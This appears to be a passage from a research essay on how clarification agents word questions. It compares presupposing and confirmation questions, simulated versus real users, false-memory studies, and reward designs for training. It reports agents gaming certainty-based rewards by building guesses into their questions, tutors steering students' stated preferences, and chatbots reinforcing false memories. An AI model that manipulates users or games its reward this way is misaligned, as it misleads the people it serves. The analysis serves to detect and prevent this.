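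None of these instructions covers a question with a wrong assumption. "Shall I book an aisle seat on your morning flight?" is specific and relevant, so it passes the strict customer's test. A simulated customer that wants an aisle seat on the evening flight can say "yes" without breaking any rule.

Simulated customers tend to say more than the question requires, though. In the sneaker example, before answering the question about payment, the customer restated the whole exchange, including the old and new shoes. If the assistant had assumed the wrong shoes, this reply would have exposed the mistake. But we can't tell from one reply how often that would happen.

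### Do simulated users object less than people?

We know of no study that directly compares how often simulated users and people object to the same wrong assumptions. Researchers have measured pushback more generally, and their results conflict.

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, had 451 people play the customer in τ-bench and compared them with 31 simulated customers on the same 165 tasks. The agent succeeded 63.6% of the time with people and up to 77.8% of the time with simulated customers. As the customer, GPT-4o was polite in 49% of turns, compared with 15% for people, and switched to a different approach in 19.1%, compared with 8.4%. For example, a simulated customer might offer another email address where a person would complain that the whole thing was ridiculous.

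Zhou and colleagues conclude that simulated users push back less often than people do when an interaction goes wrong. A likely reason, given in *Simulated Customers Never Walk Away* (2026), is that language models are generally too agreeable and remain so when they play users. But Zhou and colleagues counted certain words and phrases across all of a customer's turns, so their figures don't show how customers responded to particular mistakes.

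Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations with ChatGPT in which the assistant had explicitly disagreed or agreed with a position the user had stated. Several models then wrote the user's next message, and a judge model labelled both these messages and the real ones. A message counted as pushback if it doubted or rejected what the assistant said, or insisted on the user's position.

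| Who wrote the reply | Pushback after the assistant disagreed | Pushback after the assistant agreed |
|---|---|---|
| Real users | 20.5% | 8.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 27.1% | 27.1% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 33.8% | 25.6% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 43.4% | 23.6% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 13.5% | 7.1% |

Most of these simulated users objected more than people did. The Claude figures come from only about 200 conversations, and the judge may have missed many objections, because it caught fewer than half of the disagreements in a separate dataset.

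Luna's objections depended mainly on whether the assistant seemed right. When the assistant disagreed with the user, Luna pushed back 21% of the time if a judge model considered the assistant correct and 49% of the time if it didn't. Real users pushed back 19% and 24% of the time. Luna sometimes argued against the position it was playing. Huang had another model read 20 conversations in which the assistant had endorsed a user's mistaken claim. Luna corrected the claim in 10 of them, and none of the real users did.

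It is hard to predict from this how Luna would handle the aisle-seat question. Assuming that somebody wants a morning flight isn't a factual error of the kind Luna tends to correct. A simulated traveller whose instructions mention the evening might still treat the assumption as an error, or might just answer about the seat. Another difference is that Huang studied open disagreement, which is easier to notice than a phrase like "your morning flight".

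Luna was also much more likely than real users to reply to disagreement by saying that the assistant had misread the request (21.2% of replies, compared with 5.7%), often beginning with "I meant". A traveller would need to send a message like this to correct a wrong assumption. If we count these messages together with pushback, Luna objected 48.3% of the time and real users 26.2%.

Suppose that half of simulated evening travellers object to "your morning flight" but only a quarter of real ones do. If the assistant starts out 60% confident that the flight is in the morning, the aisle-seat question gives 0.32 bits of information about the flight in training and 0.14 bits with people. When the traveller doesn't object, the correct belief in the morning flight is 75% in training (0.6 ÷ 0.8) and 67% with people (0.6 ÷ 0.9). An assistant trained on simulated users who object too readily therefore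 learns to read too much into a real user's silence. Simulated users who never object cause a different problem, because the assistant's mistakes go unnoticed.

The human rate depends heavily on what researchers count. Huang's 20.5% comes from the clearest disagreements, while the rate in a small random sample was 8–10%. In *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (Naous, Boutilier and colleagues, 2026), a model labelled about 14% of users' follow-up messages as critiques. The same paper cites an analysis by Baumann and colleagues (2026) in which users pushed back 44% of the time, counting corrections and interruptions.

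Naous and colleagues also tested whether simulated users criticize the assistant at the same points as real ones, on a scale where 100 is a perfect match. A small model told to act like a user scored 57, and one of the same size trained on real users' messages scored 72. For a model about seven times larger, the scores were 72 and 74, so training helped much less. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 79 without such training, but it also produced the labels and judged the replies, which may have favoured it.

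### How wording changes what people report

Psychologists began studying these effects in eyewitnesses. Loftus and Palmer (1974) showed students films of car crashes and asked how fast the cars were going when they "smashed into", "collided with", "bumped into", "hit" or "contacted" each other. There were 45 students, nine for each verb, according to tutor2u's study guide *Misleading Information*. The review *Visual memory* reports that the average estimate rose from 32 miles per hour for "contacted" to 41 for "smashed".

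This famous result has replicated poorly. Holmes, Kassin and Flusberg (2024), in *When does suggestive language shape memory for car accidents?*, tested 1,204 people and found no overall difference between "smashed" and "hit", or between "smashed" and "contacted". They list three earlier studies that also found no effect, and others that found it only in some settings or age groups. *Reconstruction of automobile destruction*, an entry in FORRT's replication database, records another failed attempt, which used collisions in sport instead of car crashes.

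All of these studies used verbs that hint at an answer, so they are about leading questions. Evidence on presuppositions comes from experiments with questions about things that were never there. *Leading Questions and the Eyewitness Report* (Loftus, 1975) describes one by Loftus and Zanni, who showed 100 students a film of a car accident. They asked half the students questions like "Did you see a broken headlight?" and the other half "Did you see the broken headlight?", which assumes there was one. Students whose questions used "the" were more likely to say "yes", whether or not the film had shown the item.

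Loftus's final experiment compares the two kinds of question most directly. She showed 150 students a film, taken from inside a car that hits a baby carriage, with no school bus in it. Fifty students then answered "Did you see a school bus in the film?", where "no" denies seeing a bus. Another 50 answered "Did you see the children getting on the school bus?", where "no" denies only seeing the children get on. The last 50 answered neither question. A week later, all 150 students answered the first question. Loftus did the same with four other things that weren't in the film.

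| Question straight after the film | Reported seeing the bus a week later | Average for all five false items |
|---|---|---|
| None about the item | 6% | 8.4% |
| Direct question | 12% | 15.6% |
| Presupposing question | 26% | 29.2% |

Mentioning an item that was not in the film raised false reports of it by about 7 percentage points, and presupposing that the item was there raised them by another 14. Loftus also asked the students 40 other questions straight after the film so that they would be less likely to notice the false assumptions. People may more easily notice a false assumption in a single question from an assistant.

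Two of her other experiments gave similar results. In one, some students answered a question about a car's speed "when it passed the barn", although there was no barn. Later, 17.3% of them reported seeing one, compared with 2.7% of those whose question left it out. In the other, a yes-or-no question about the leader of a group of eight demonstrators referred to them as either "the four" or "the twelve". A week later, the students remembered an average of 6.4 demonstrators after "four" and 8.85 after "twelve".

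Unlike a witness recalling a brief event, a traveller usually knows which flight they want, but wording can also affect what people say about their own lives. In an unpublished study of 40 people that Loftus describes, those asked "Do you get headaches frequently, and, if so, how often?" reported an average of 2.2 headaches a week. Those asked the same question with "occasionally" in place of "frequently" reported an average of 0.7.

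Some people also tend to agree with whatever a question proposes, which survey researchers call *acquiescence bias*. This would produce too many "yes" answers to a confirmation question such as "Do you want a morning flight?" A presupposing question can get its assumption accepted without this bias, because even a "no" leaves the assumption unchallenged.

Some replication evidence supports the broader finding that misleading information after an event can change what people remember. FORRT's *Studies published in the 1970s* records one successful replication of a 1978 experiment by Loftus and colleagues on this effect.

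### When a chatbot asks the questions

In *Conversational AI Powered by Large Language Models Amplifies False Memories*, Chan, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024) tested whether a chatbot could plant false memories in this way. They showed 200 people a silent security video of a shop robbery. Three of the four groups then answered 25 yes-or-no questions, five of them misleading. One of the five was about a security camera in front of the store "where the robbers dropped off the car", although the robbers had arrived on foot.

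One group filled in a form, another answered a chatbot that worked through a fixed script, and a third answered a chatbot that used a language model to comment on each reply. The fourth group skipped the questions. The researchers then tested everyone's memory, immediately and again after a week. These are the average shares of the five false details that people accepted:

| Group | Immediately | After a week |
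|---|---|---|
| No questions | 10.8% | 20.4% |
| Form | 21.6% | 29.2% |
| Scripted chatbot | 26.8% | 28.4% |
| Chatbot with a language model | 36.4% | 36.8% |

The form and the scripted chatbot did not differ significantly, so asking the questions in a chat made little difference. The language-model chatbot asked the same questions but was instructed to agree with each answer and reinforce it. For instance, it could tell a witness who had said "yes" that the answer was correct and that the camera had probably filmed the robbers' vehicle. The additional false memories therefore probably came from this feedback rather than the questions. A travel assistant would give similar feedback if it followed a "yes" with "Great, an aisle seat on the morning flight."

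The effect also looks smaller after a week because people who hadn't answered any questions made more mistakes by then. The gap between them and the language-model group fell from about 26 percentage points to 16.

In *Slip Through the Chat* (Pataranutaporn, Archiwaranguprok and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up study with 180 people, chatbots slipped small pieces of misinformation into conversations about an article. According to PsyPost's *Conversational AI can increase false memory formation*, the chatbots also made people less confident in what they remembered correctly. PsyPost notes that the researchers tested memory only immediately afterward, and that the article had little personal relevance to the participants. People's memories of their own travel plans might be harder to distort.

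Chatbots can also make people surer of a guess without giving them new evidence for it. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) had 557 people play a version of Wason's number game with a chatbot. The hidden rule was that all three numbers were even. In each round, people stated their guess and their confidence in it, and then the chatbot showed them another example. Of the people shown randomly chosen examples, 29.5% found the rule, compared with 8.4% of those shown examples chosen to fit their guess and 5.9% of those who used the chatbot with its ordinary behaviour. The ordinary chatbot raised people's confidence about as much as one told to be agreeable.

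Batista and Griffiths show that this can happen even to people who reason perfectly from what they see. Suppose people begin with the same evidence, and each picks a guess with a probability equal to their belief in it. The chatbot then chooses an example that fits the guess, and the person treats it as ordinary evidence. Across all the guesses, the examples turn up exactly as often as people's beliefs predict, so conservation of expected evidence holds and the average belief in any rule doesn't change. But a person who keeps seeing examples chosen to fit one guess becomes more and more certain of it. A check that compares average beliefs before and after would miss this, as it would miss the aisle-or-window mistake described earlier. An assistant that asks a presupposing question differs from this chatbot in that it reinforces its own guess rather than the user's.

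### Four ways to harm the user

The most obvious harm is that the assistant does the wrong task. Suppose a customer wants grey sneakers, and the assistant asks, "Shall I charge the black sneakers to your gift card?" The customer says "yes", thinking about the gift card, and receives black sneakers. None of these studies measured how often this happens, so the harm is an inference. An automatic check could miss the error. In Zhou and colleagues' experiment, people judged that the agent had failed or only partly succeeded in 33% of the conversations that τ-bench had marked as successes. They also judged that it had succeeded in 70.6% of the conversations marked as failures.

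A question can also change what the user says they want. The simulated student who asked for stories then agreed to hands-on lessons, although the tutor prompted this with a statement, not a question. The headache study shows that wording can change what people report about themselves. Neither result shows that a presupposing question changes a real user's preferences.

Even if the user's mind doesn't change, the record may show a statement or choice they never made. If a witness says "yes" to the question about the security camera, the transcript includes a car that the witness never mentioned, and an investigator could start looking for it. Chan and colleagues' experiment used false details like this in its interviews but didn't test how people would use the transcripts. Similarly, a hypothetical company could ask a caller, "Would you like a copy of the recording?" and log either answer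 as agreement to being recorded.

Finally, users may believe somebody consulted them when nobody did. A patient who hasn't decided whether to have an operation might be asked, "Would Thursday suit you for the operation?" By discussing the day, she may come to feel she took part in the decision to operate. This is also an inference, because none of these experiments asked people whether they felt consulted. The closest evidence is that people questioned by Chan and colleagues' language-model chatbot were about twice as confident in their false memories as people who hadn't answered any questions.

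### When people correct the assumption

People often resist a false assumption. A week after Loftus's presupposing questions, about 71% of the answers still correctly denied the false items. Even the most effective chatbot in Chan and colleagues' experiment failed to plant 64% of its false details. But these people may not have objected when they first heard the assumption. In the experiment with the demonstrators, the students could only circle "yes" or "no", so they couldn't object on the form. An assistant that offers only "yes" and "no" buttons would also keep users from objecting, while a free-text reply would let them correct the assumption.

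A user's response also depends on whether they can check the assumption. Dodd and Bradshaw single out presuppositions that might be true but that the listener cannot confirm. Earlier research suggested that people would probably treat these as fact. For example, a traveller knows whether they asked for the morning flight, but may not know whether the evening flight still has seats.

People may be harder to mislead if they have already given their own account. Holmes and colleagues found that participants who wrote longer descriptions of the crash were less affected by the verb in the later question. They hadn't planned this analysis, and people who write more may simply have paid more attention. By the same reasoning, a traveller who has explained why they need an evening flight should be more likely to notice the error in "your morning flight" than one who has only asked for a Tuesday flight.

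Attention seems to matter too. In *Perceptual Load Affects Eyewitness Accuracy and Susceptibility to Leading Questions*, a leading question about a stapler changed the result by about 7 percentage points when the event demanded little attention and by 30 when it demanded a lot. The difference was no longer statistically significant after the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons.

Some users object by leaving. In Huang's data, real users left the conversation slightly more often after the assistant disagreed with them. In a random sample that counted those who left as not pushing back, the pushback rate after disagreement was 14%, compared with 20.5% among users who replied. Simulated users rarely leave, so an assistant trained with them is trained on few examples of users who book elsewhere after reading an assumption such as "your morning flight".

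## When is it right to ask for confirmation, and how can the two kinds be told apart?

Confirmation questions mention the assistant's guess, as presupposing questions do, so a developer who tries to remove presupposing questions could easily remove confirmation questions too. That would be a mistake, because a question like "Do you want a morning flight?" takes one word to answer and lets the user correct a wrong guess before it does any harm.

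People often ask for confirmation when they work together. In *Referential ambiguity and clarification requests*, Madge, Purver and Poesio (2025) studied 100 conversations from a Minecraft task in which one person, the architect, could see a target structure and told another, the builder, how to build it. The conversations contained 218 confirmation questions and 182 clarification questions. Builders often placed some blocks and then asked "like that?" None of the language models in the study did this, though they sometimes asked for confirmation in words. Where one builder asked "diagonally or nah?", a model asked a long question beginning "Is it correct to assume".

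Acting first and asking afterwards makes sense with toy blocks because they are easy to move, but an assistant needs to ask before it books a non-refundable flight.

### Testing a likely guess

Asking about the most likely option can also be the best way to learn. If the assistant can ask about only one flight at a time, and users answer truthfully, no other flight is more informative to ask about. Suppose the assistant thinks there is a 60% chance that the user wants the morning flight, and a 20% chance each for the afternoon and evening flights. "Do you want the morning flight?" then yields 0.97 bits on average, while "Do you want the evening flight?" yields only 0.72.

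In *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, Klayman and Ha (1987) defend a broader habit, the *positive test strategy*, of checking cases where the guess predicts a "yes". They show that it works well when what is being predicted is rare and the guess covers about the right number of cases. For example, researchers with a theory about who is at risk of AIDS can test it by examining people in the supposed risk group, where they will soon find some who are healthy. Patients outside that group would be much harder to find because they are so rare.

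The same applies to flights. Suppose a traveller would accept 10 flights out of 100, and the assistant's guess also picks out 10, 6 of which the traveller would accept. A question about a flight that fits the guess has a 40% chance of showing that the guess is wrong, while a question about one of the other 90 has only about a 4% chance.

The strategy fails when the guess is too narrow. Klayman and Ha imagine a manufacturer who believes that television commercials are the way to advertise, when any visual medium would work. Every commercial succeeds, so testing more commercials never reveals the mistake.

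Klayman and Ha also discuss experiments in which people tried to find out whether someone was an extrovert. Many chose to ask, "What would you do if you wanted to liven things up at a party?" Introverts and extroverts both accept the premise and give similar answers, so the question reveals little. It is open-ended, but it has the same defect as the aisle-seat question. Klayman and Ha argue that the positive test strategy isn't to blame. "Are you shy?" also tests a guess by looking for a "yes", but an extrovert can answer "no".

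### Information and value

Suppose the assistant is 95% sure that the traveller wants the morning flight, and there is one other flight. A truthful answer to "Do you want the morning flight?" provides only

$$-(0.95\log_2 0.95 + 0.05\log_2 0.05) = 0.286 \text{ bits}$$

To decide whether to ask, the assistant also needs to know what a mistake would cost. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) calculate the value of a question as

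$$\text{value}(q) = \sum_a p(a \mid q)\,V(b_a) - V(b)$$

where *V*(*b*) is the expected result of the best available action under belief *b*, and *b*ₐ is the belief after answer *a*. Their agent asks only if this value exceeds the cost of asking.

If an assistant has a 5% chance of booking the wrong flight, and that mistake would waste $400, booking without asking has an expected loss of $20. A truthful answer removes that loss, so the question is worth $20. If answering takes a dollar's worth of the traveller's time, the assistant should ask. Now suppose the traveller is equally likely to want an aisle or a window seat, and the wrong seat would be a $1 annoyance. Asking "Aisle or window?" provides a full bit of information but is worth only 50 cents, so the assistant should pick a seat without asking. Low information is therefore not what makes a presupposing question bad.

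Dong and colleagues tested this in two guessing games with the same penalty per question. A correct animal guess earned 1 point, and a correct disease diagnosis earned 10. The agent kept asking about diseases even when a question offered only moderate information. Across all the tasks, it matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. But with one model, at the highest penalty, it seems to have overestimated the value of its questions, since it scored −0.96 while an agent that never asked scored 0.

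Stakes can also change which question to ask first. In *Game of Thought*, Cui, Ling and Ng (2026) consider three items and three questions, each of which singles out one item. If the items are equally likely, the questions are equally informative. But suppose each question asked adds a penalty of 3 points when the hidden item is the first one and 2 points when it is either of the others, as when a delay matters more for one disease. Choosing the first question at random gives a worst-case expected penalty of 5 points. Starting with the high-penalty item three quarters of the time reduces that to 3.75.

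Confirmation is worth less if the user can easily fix a mistake afterwards. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* tested assistants with and without letting the user correct the answer. When corrections were possible, the assistant that calculated the value of information asked fewer questions and needed less help overall, counting corrections, while the other methods needed more.

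Unreliable answers also reduce the value of asking. *CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on personalized agents, shows that an assistant that asks and then does whatever the user says burdens the user with a question and still risks acting on a wrong answer. If 5% of answers are wrong, it does no better than an assistant that acts without asking on a guess that is 95% likely to be right. If 10% are wrong, a "no" still leaves a 68% chance that the traveller wants the morning flight, so the assistant should check again before switching.

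However, calculating a question's value doesn't expose presupposing questions. With $400 at stake, the scorer's rise from 60% to an average of 88% makes the aisle-seat question look worth $112, even though the same travellers still end up on the wrong flight.

### Telling the two kinds apart

A developer can tell the two kinds of question apart by how the scorer and the user respond to them. As before, the table assumes that 60% of travellers want the morning flight, 80% say "yes" to the aisle seat, nobody objects, and the scorer accepts the built-in guess. The scorer's percentages are the probability it assigns to the traveller wanting the morning flight.

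| Test | "Do you want a morning flight?" | "Shall I book an aisle seat on your morning flight?" | Access needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap "yes" for "no" | 100% becomes 0% | 90% becomes 80% | Scorer |
| Average the scorer's belief over the answers | 60%, as before the question | 88%, up from 60% | Scorer, and how often each answer occurs |
| Delete the answer | 60% | 88% if the wording alone moves the scorer, otherwise 60% | Scorer |
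| Name the evening flight instead | The same traveller ends up with the same flight | The scorer's belief follows the wording | Scorer and simulated user |
| Ask "Morning or evening?" and compare | 60% choose the morning either way | 60% choose the morning, but the scorer is 88% sure | Users, and the scorer for the aisle-seat question |
| Compare certainty with the truth | Certain and always right | 88% sure on average, right 60% of the time | Scorer and true intent |

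Nobody appears to have used any of these tests to sort a clarification agent's questions by wording, although researchers have run some of them for other purposes.

### Tests that need only the scorer

Swapping the answer is the easiest test, because the developer only has to edit one word of the transcript and read the scorer's odds again. With the aisle-seat question, the odds in favour of the morning flight rise from 1.5 to 1 before the question to 9 to 1 after "yes" and 4 to 1 after "no". By Bayes' rule, these changes imply that "yes" is 6 times as likely from a morning traveller as from an evening one, and "no" is 2.7 times as likely. These ratios can't both be right if "yes" and "no" are the only possible replies.

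The swap doesn't detect leading questions, since a "no" to "You'd prefer the morning, wouldn't you?" still counts against the morning. It can also wrongly flag a question if travellers usually object to a wrong assumption, because "yes" and "no" then both support the morning flight. *Are LLM Belief Updates Consistent with Bayes' Theorem?* (Imran, Kendiukhov et al., 2025) similarly compares how far models' beliefs moved on seeing evidence with how far they should have moved, but it uses general propositions rather than users' answers.

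Averaging avoids the false alarm if the developer includes objections among the answers. If four in five evening travellers object, the probability the scorer gives the morning flight falls to zero for them (32% of all travellers) and rises to 88% for everyone else, so the average stays at 60%, as it should. The developer should also count how often real or simulated users give each answer, because the scorer's own predictions can hide the effect of a leading question. Averaging still fails to detect a scorer that reads "aisle" as "morning" and "window" as "evening", as explained earlier.

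A developer should get the probabilities for the "yes" and "no" versions in separate chats, so that the model can't adjust one answer to fit the other. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tests whether models' probabilities for forecasting questions are consistent, first in separate chats and then within a single chat, which is a weaker test.

Stated probabilities may also be incomplete. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) asked models for the probability of a diagnosis and, in a separate chat, for a decision about the same patient. The decisions reflected information about the diagnosis that the stated probabilities left out, though the gap was small for the strongest models. A scorer's stated beliefs could therefore pass the averaging test even if its decisions depend on beliefs it didn't state.

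The closest existing tests examine models' own output instead of users' replies. For example, *From Drift to Coherence* (2026) checks whether a model's predictions stay the same on average as it adds to its own text. Dong and colleagues' agent already estimates its current belief, the chance of each answer and its belief after each answer, so averaging would need no extra model calls. *Active Task Disambiguation with LLMs* (2025), another method for choosing questions, assumes without testing that the probabilities of the answers add up correctly across the user's possible intents.

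A developer who has only saved conversations could use the Martingale Score that He and colleagues applied to models' written reasoning. It is the slope β₁ in

$$b_{\text{after}} - b_{\text{before}} = \beta_0 + \beta_1\, b_{\text{before}} + \text{error}$$

A positive slope means that beliefs tend to move further in the direction they already lean, but the slope doesn't always detect an agent that steers everybody the same way. If a tutor always leaves the scorer 95% sure that the student prefers hands-on work, the change from a starting belief *b* is 0.95 − *b* and the slope is −1, which looks like the opposite of stubbornness. The steering would show up in the average change.

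Deleting the user's answer shows whether the question alone changed the scorer's estimate. Li and colleagues and Kong and colleagues already do this for every clarifying question during training, but they use the result as a reward and don't break it down by wording. To measure how far the wording alone moved the estimate, a developer would also need the estimate from before the question. The test misses cases where the estimate shifts toward the question's assumption only after the user replies without objecting to it, because the change then appears to come from the reply.

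### Tests that need a user

To test the rival guess, the developer replaces "your morning flight" with "your evening flight" and asks a fresh copy of the same simulated traveller the new question. A traveller who wants the evening flight answers "no" to "Do you want a morning flight?" and "yes" to "Do you want an evening flight?", so the scorer reaches the same belief both times. With the two aisle-seat questions, the traveller gives the same answer about the seat, but the scorer reaches opposite beliefs about the flight.

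The simulated traveller should reply afresh. If the traveller would object to the wrong flight, reusing the old "yes" would make a reasonable scorer seem to give credit too easily. The test also misses any error that affects both versions equally, such as always reading "aisle" as "morning".

Researchers have varied the wording of users' requests in this way, but apparently not the wording of an agent's own questions. Sathyanathan and colleagues gave a language model examples and a description of each strength of presupposition, then had it write the matching queries. A developer could produce the rival versions of an agent's question in much the same way. *What LLM Agents See and What Users Say* (2026) describes a study by Sahoo (2026) in which a request either stated the user's assumption openly or presupposed it. When the assumption was stated, models made fewer unjustified tool calls,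 though two of the three also made fewer justified ones.

The best test for a leading question is to ask the neutral version instead, which an outsider can do without access to the scorer. If 60% of travellers choose the morning when asked "Morning or evening?" but 80% say "yes" to "You'd prefer the morning, wouldn't you?", the wording has changed the answers. Real people's answers to one version can affect their answers to the other, so the developer should assign each person one version at random. About 80 people per version would give an 80% chance of detecting a difference this large at the 5% significance level.

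For a presupposing question, the neutral answers have to be compared with what the scorer believes, because the answers about the seat don't mention the flight. Asking the neutral question later in the same conversation is less reliable, since the earlier wording may have influenced the traveller. Loftus's eyewitness experiments randomly assigned people to different wordings, but no study of clarification agents seems to have done so.

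### Comparing certainty with the truth

The last test catches errors the others miss. If 60% of travellers choose the aisle regardless of which flight they want, the scorer that treats "aisle" as "morning" and "window" as "evening" assigns full certainty every time but is right only 52% of the time.

The test doesn't show what caused the error, which could be the question, a misread answer or a poor starting belief. It can also miss a presupposing question if the guess is usually right. If 88% of travellers wanted the morning flight, a scorer whose estimates rose from 60% to an average of 88% would look accurate overall, although the question had revealed nothing about any of them.

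Dong and colleagues ran a version of this test on their question-asking agents. They compared the probability each model gave its top guess with how often that guess was correct, and found the probabilities reasonably accurate for animals but less so for diseases. They could do this because the tasks had known answers. Once an assistant is in use, a company has to rely on cancellations, returns and complaints, which leave out customers who accept the wrong flight or never realize they had a choice.

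## Which changes to training remove the payoff?

A developer can change what the reward measures, which model computes it, how much it counts and which questions the assistant may ask. Researchers have tried versions of all these changes, but they measured task success and how often agents asked questions, not how agents worded them. The results below on presupposing questions therefore come from calculations on the aisle-seat example, under the same assumptions as before.

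### Reward accuracy instead of certainty

A grounded reward penalizes wrong guesses. When the reward is the change in log accuracy, the aisle-seat question loses 0.39 bits on average instead of gaining 0.45.

The best evidence comes from Wan and colleagues, who trained tutors with accuracy rewards and with certainty rewards. In one version of their paper, the accuracy-trained tutors adapted to the student better than the baseline in 63% to 75% of comparisons, while the certainty-trained tutors did so in about 50% on average. After about 10,000 training steps, the tutor rewarded for the change in accuracy also learned to find out the student's preference in the first turn.

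Grounding takes no extra work in simulation, where the training program knows the true intent, but real users' intents are not labeled. Deng and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and suggest that future work look for weaker signals.

The simulated user also has to answer correctly. Li and colleagues replaced GPT-4o, their usual simulated user, with two smaller models that received the same instructions. The larger one followed its instructions in all eight conversations they checked by hand, and the smaller one in only one. For example, when asked which expense it meant, the smaller model named research and development, although its instructions specified selling and administrative costs. The agent trained with this model asked about only 46% of ambiguous requests, compared with 87% for the agent trained with GPT-4o. A grounded reward can penalize a good question if the reply is wrong,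 so the agent may learn not to ask.

Even with correct replies, a grounded reward gives credit for lucky guesses, and the aisle-seat question comes out ahead on average if the guess is right more than about 77% of the time. A designer can prevent this by starting the scorer at the true frequencies. If 90% of travellers want the morning flight and the scorer starts at 90%, wording that pushes it higher loses reward on average. The designer should also avoid capping losses more tightly than gains, as Li and colleagues do.

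### Stop the agent from scoring itself

When an agent scores its own questions, training the agent also changes the scorer. Deng and colleagues prevent training from directly adjusting the scorer's probabilities to raise the reward, but the same network writes the questions and supplies the probabilities, so every update can still alter both.

To test the alternative, Li and colleagues trained one agent with a frozen scorer and another that scored its own questions. The table also includes a third agent, which they trained without the information reward but with the same bonus for asking about ambiguous requests. F1 measures how closely an agent's answers match the correct ones, and 1 is a perfect match.

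| Scorer | F1 overall | F1 after asking | Asks about ambiguous requests | Asks about clear requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen | 0.795 | 0.768 | 87.3% | 26.0% |
| The agent itself | 0.607 | 0.359 | 23.3% | 9.8% |
| No information reward | 0.744 | 0.700 | 76.3% | 16.7% |

Training with the self-scored reward did worse than training with no information reward. Li and colleagues attribute this to the score drifting as the agent changes, so that it stops being a consistent guide to which questions are good.

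However, the agent doesn't seem to have inflated its own score. Its average training reward rose only from 0.47 to 0.53, while the reward with the frozen scorer rose from 0.62 to 0.78. An agent that had learned to exploit its scorer would probably have shown a steeper rise. Both scorers used the correct answer, so the comparison shows the effect of self-scoring, not grounding, and each result comes from a single run. Self-scoring isn't always this harmful, since Deng and colleagues' agent and Kong and colleagues' agent both scored themselves and still improved.

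Freezing a scorer also preserves its mistakes. Wan and colleagues' scorer never changed during training, and their certainty-trained tutors still steered students towards hands-on lessons. A frozen scorer that accepts the presupposition in "your morning flight" over-rewards the aisle-seat question by the same amount throughout training.

### Credit only what the reply adds

If the designer keeps the question in both contexts and removes only the reply, any change caused by the wording alone cancels out. Li and colleagues and Kong and colleagues both do this, but neither group compared it with leaving the question out of the "before" context. Their experiments therefore show that their rewards help overall, but not how much this choice contributes.

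Deng and colleagues' full reward subtracts the probability of the true goal before the exchange from the probability afterwards, and leaves the question out of the "before" context. Average task success was 17.8% with this reward and 12.8% with a version that used only the probability afterwards, while an agent that asked no clarifying questions succeeded 15.4% of the time. Most of the gap between the two versions came from a test set of only 50 airline tasks, where success was 17.3% with the subtraction and 10.0% without it.

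In theory, the subtraction should have made almost no difference. The training algorithm compares eight responses to the same conversation, and the "before" probability is the same for all eight, so subtracting it leaves the differences between their scores unchanged. The gap may therefore come from chance or from how the two versions scored a decision not to ask. The version without the subtraction did ask more often, 2.4 times per task compared with 1.3. Either way, the result doesn't show whether a before-and-after comparison discourages presupposing questions.

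Removing the reply still fails if the scorer accepts the guess only once the user has answered without objecting. A stricter method would compare the scorer's belief after the actual reply with its average belief over the replies that users with different intents would give. If *b*ₐ is the belief after reply *a* and *b̄* is that average, a reward for certainty becomes

$$r = H(\bar b) - H(b_a)$$

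After the aisle-seat question, the average belief in the morning flight is 88%, whether the scorer updates its belief on reading the question or the reply. The question's average reward falls from 0.45 bits to 0.01. "Morning or evening?" still gets 0.97 bits, because the average belief after it stays at 60%. A tutor that talks every student into saying the same thing gets no reward, because the scorer ends up equally sure about all of them.

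This method would need several simulated replies to each question. Kong and colleagues' simpler comparison, which needs no extra replies, already makes training take about 1.6 times as long. This method would also miss a scorer that interprets "aisle" as "morning" and "window" as "evening", because that mistake leaves the average at 60%. To catch it, the designer would have to use the true intent *u\** and reward log *b*ₐ(*u\**) − log *b̄*(*u\**). Under that reward, the aisle-seat question averages −0.03 bits.

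### Keep the information reward small

If the assistant also earns a reward for completing the task, it loses that reward when a question leads to the wrong booking. Kong and colleagues varied the weight on their information reward and found that performance was stable between 0.1 and 0.5 but much worse at 2.0. They conclude that too much weight makes an agent seek feedback rather than finish the task. Their main experiments used weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 on the three benchmarks, and their gate at least halves these weights.

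Weights from different papers aren't directly comparable, because the papers differ in whether and when they rescale rewards. Wan and colleagues multiplied their rewards by 9 and added them to the task reward without rescaling, while Kong and colleagues first put both rewards on the same scale. Li and colleagues multiplied their information reward by 0.3 and then rescaled it, which largely undid the multiplication. A developer who reduces a weight that is applied before rescaling may therefore change very little.

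Suppose an assistant can ask one question and earns 1 point for booking both the right flight and the right seat. If it asks "Morning or evening?" and guesses an aisle seat, it succeeds with 80% of travellers. If it asks the aisle-seat question and books the morning flight, it succeeds with 60%. A reward for certainty credits the aisle-seat question with 1.17 bits and the morning-or-evening question with 0.97, so the aisle-seat question earns more in total only if each bit is worth more than about 1 point.

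But the assistant could also ask, "Shall I book an aisle seat?" This question leads to the same bookings as "Shall I book an aisle seat on your morning flight?" and succeeds just as often, but earns only 0.72 bits. Any positive weight therefore favours adding "on your morning flight". A small weight can stop presupposing questions from displacing better ones, but it doesn't stop an assistant from adding its guess to a question it would ask anyway.

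A grounded information reward may depend less on a task reward to keep it in check. Deng and colleagues trained their model on the information reward alone and still raised average success from 15.4% to 17.8%. When Kong and colleagues removed the task reward, one of their models improved slightly and the other got slightly worse. The two studies used different tasks and models, so this comparison is only weak evidence.

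### Constrain the questions

Another approach is to restrict what the agent may ask. *MedClarify* (Wong, Heesen and colleagues, 2026) does this for an agent that questions a patient and then gives a diagnosis. The agent lists five possible diagnoses and writes questions meant to elicit evidence against the leading one and for a rival. It also writes one question to check for diseases not on the list. Its instructions forbid it to reveal the diagnosis it suspects.

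The agent then simulates a "yes" and a "no" to each question and works out a new list of diagnoses for each answer. Half of a question's score depends on information gain, 35% on how different the two lists are, and the rest on how broad a range of diagnoses the question keeps open. A question that leaves the same diagnoses in place after either answer should do badly on the second part. The information-gain part doesn't penalise such a question, because it averages the two entropies without checking that the average belief matches the belief before the question. It would give the aisle-seat question 0.38 bits.

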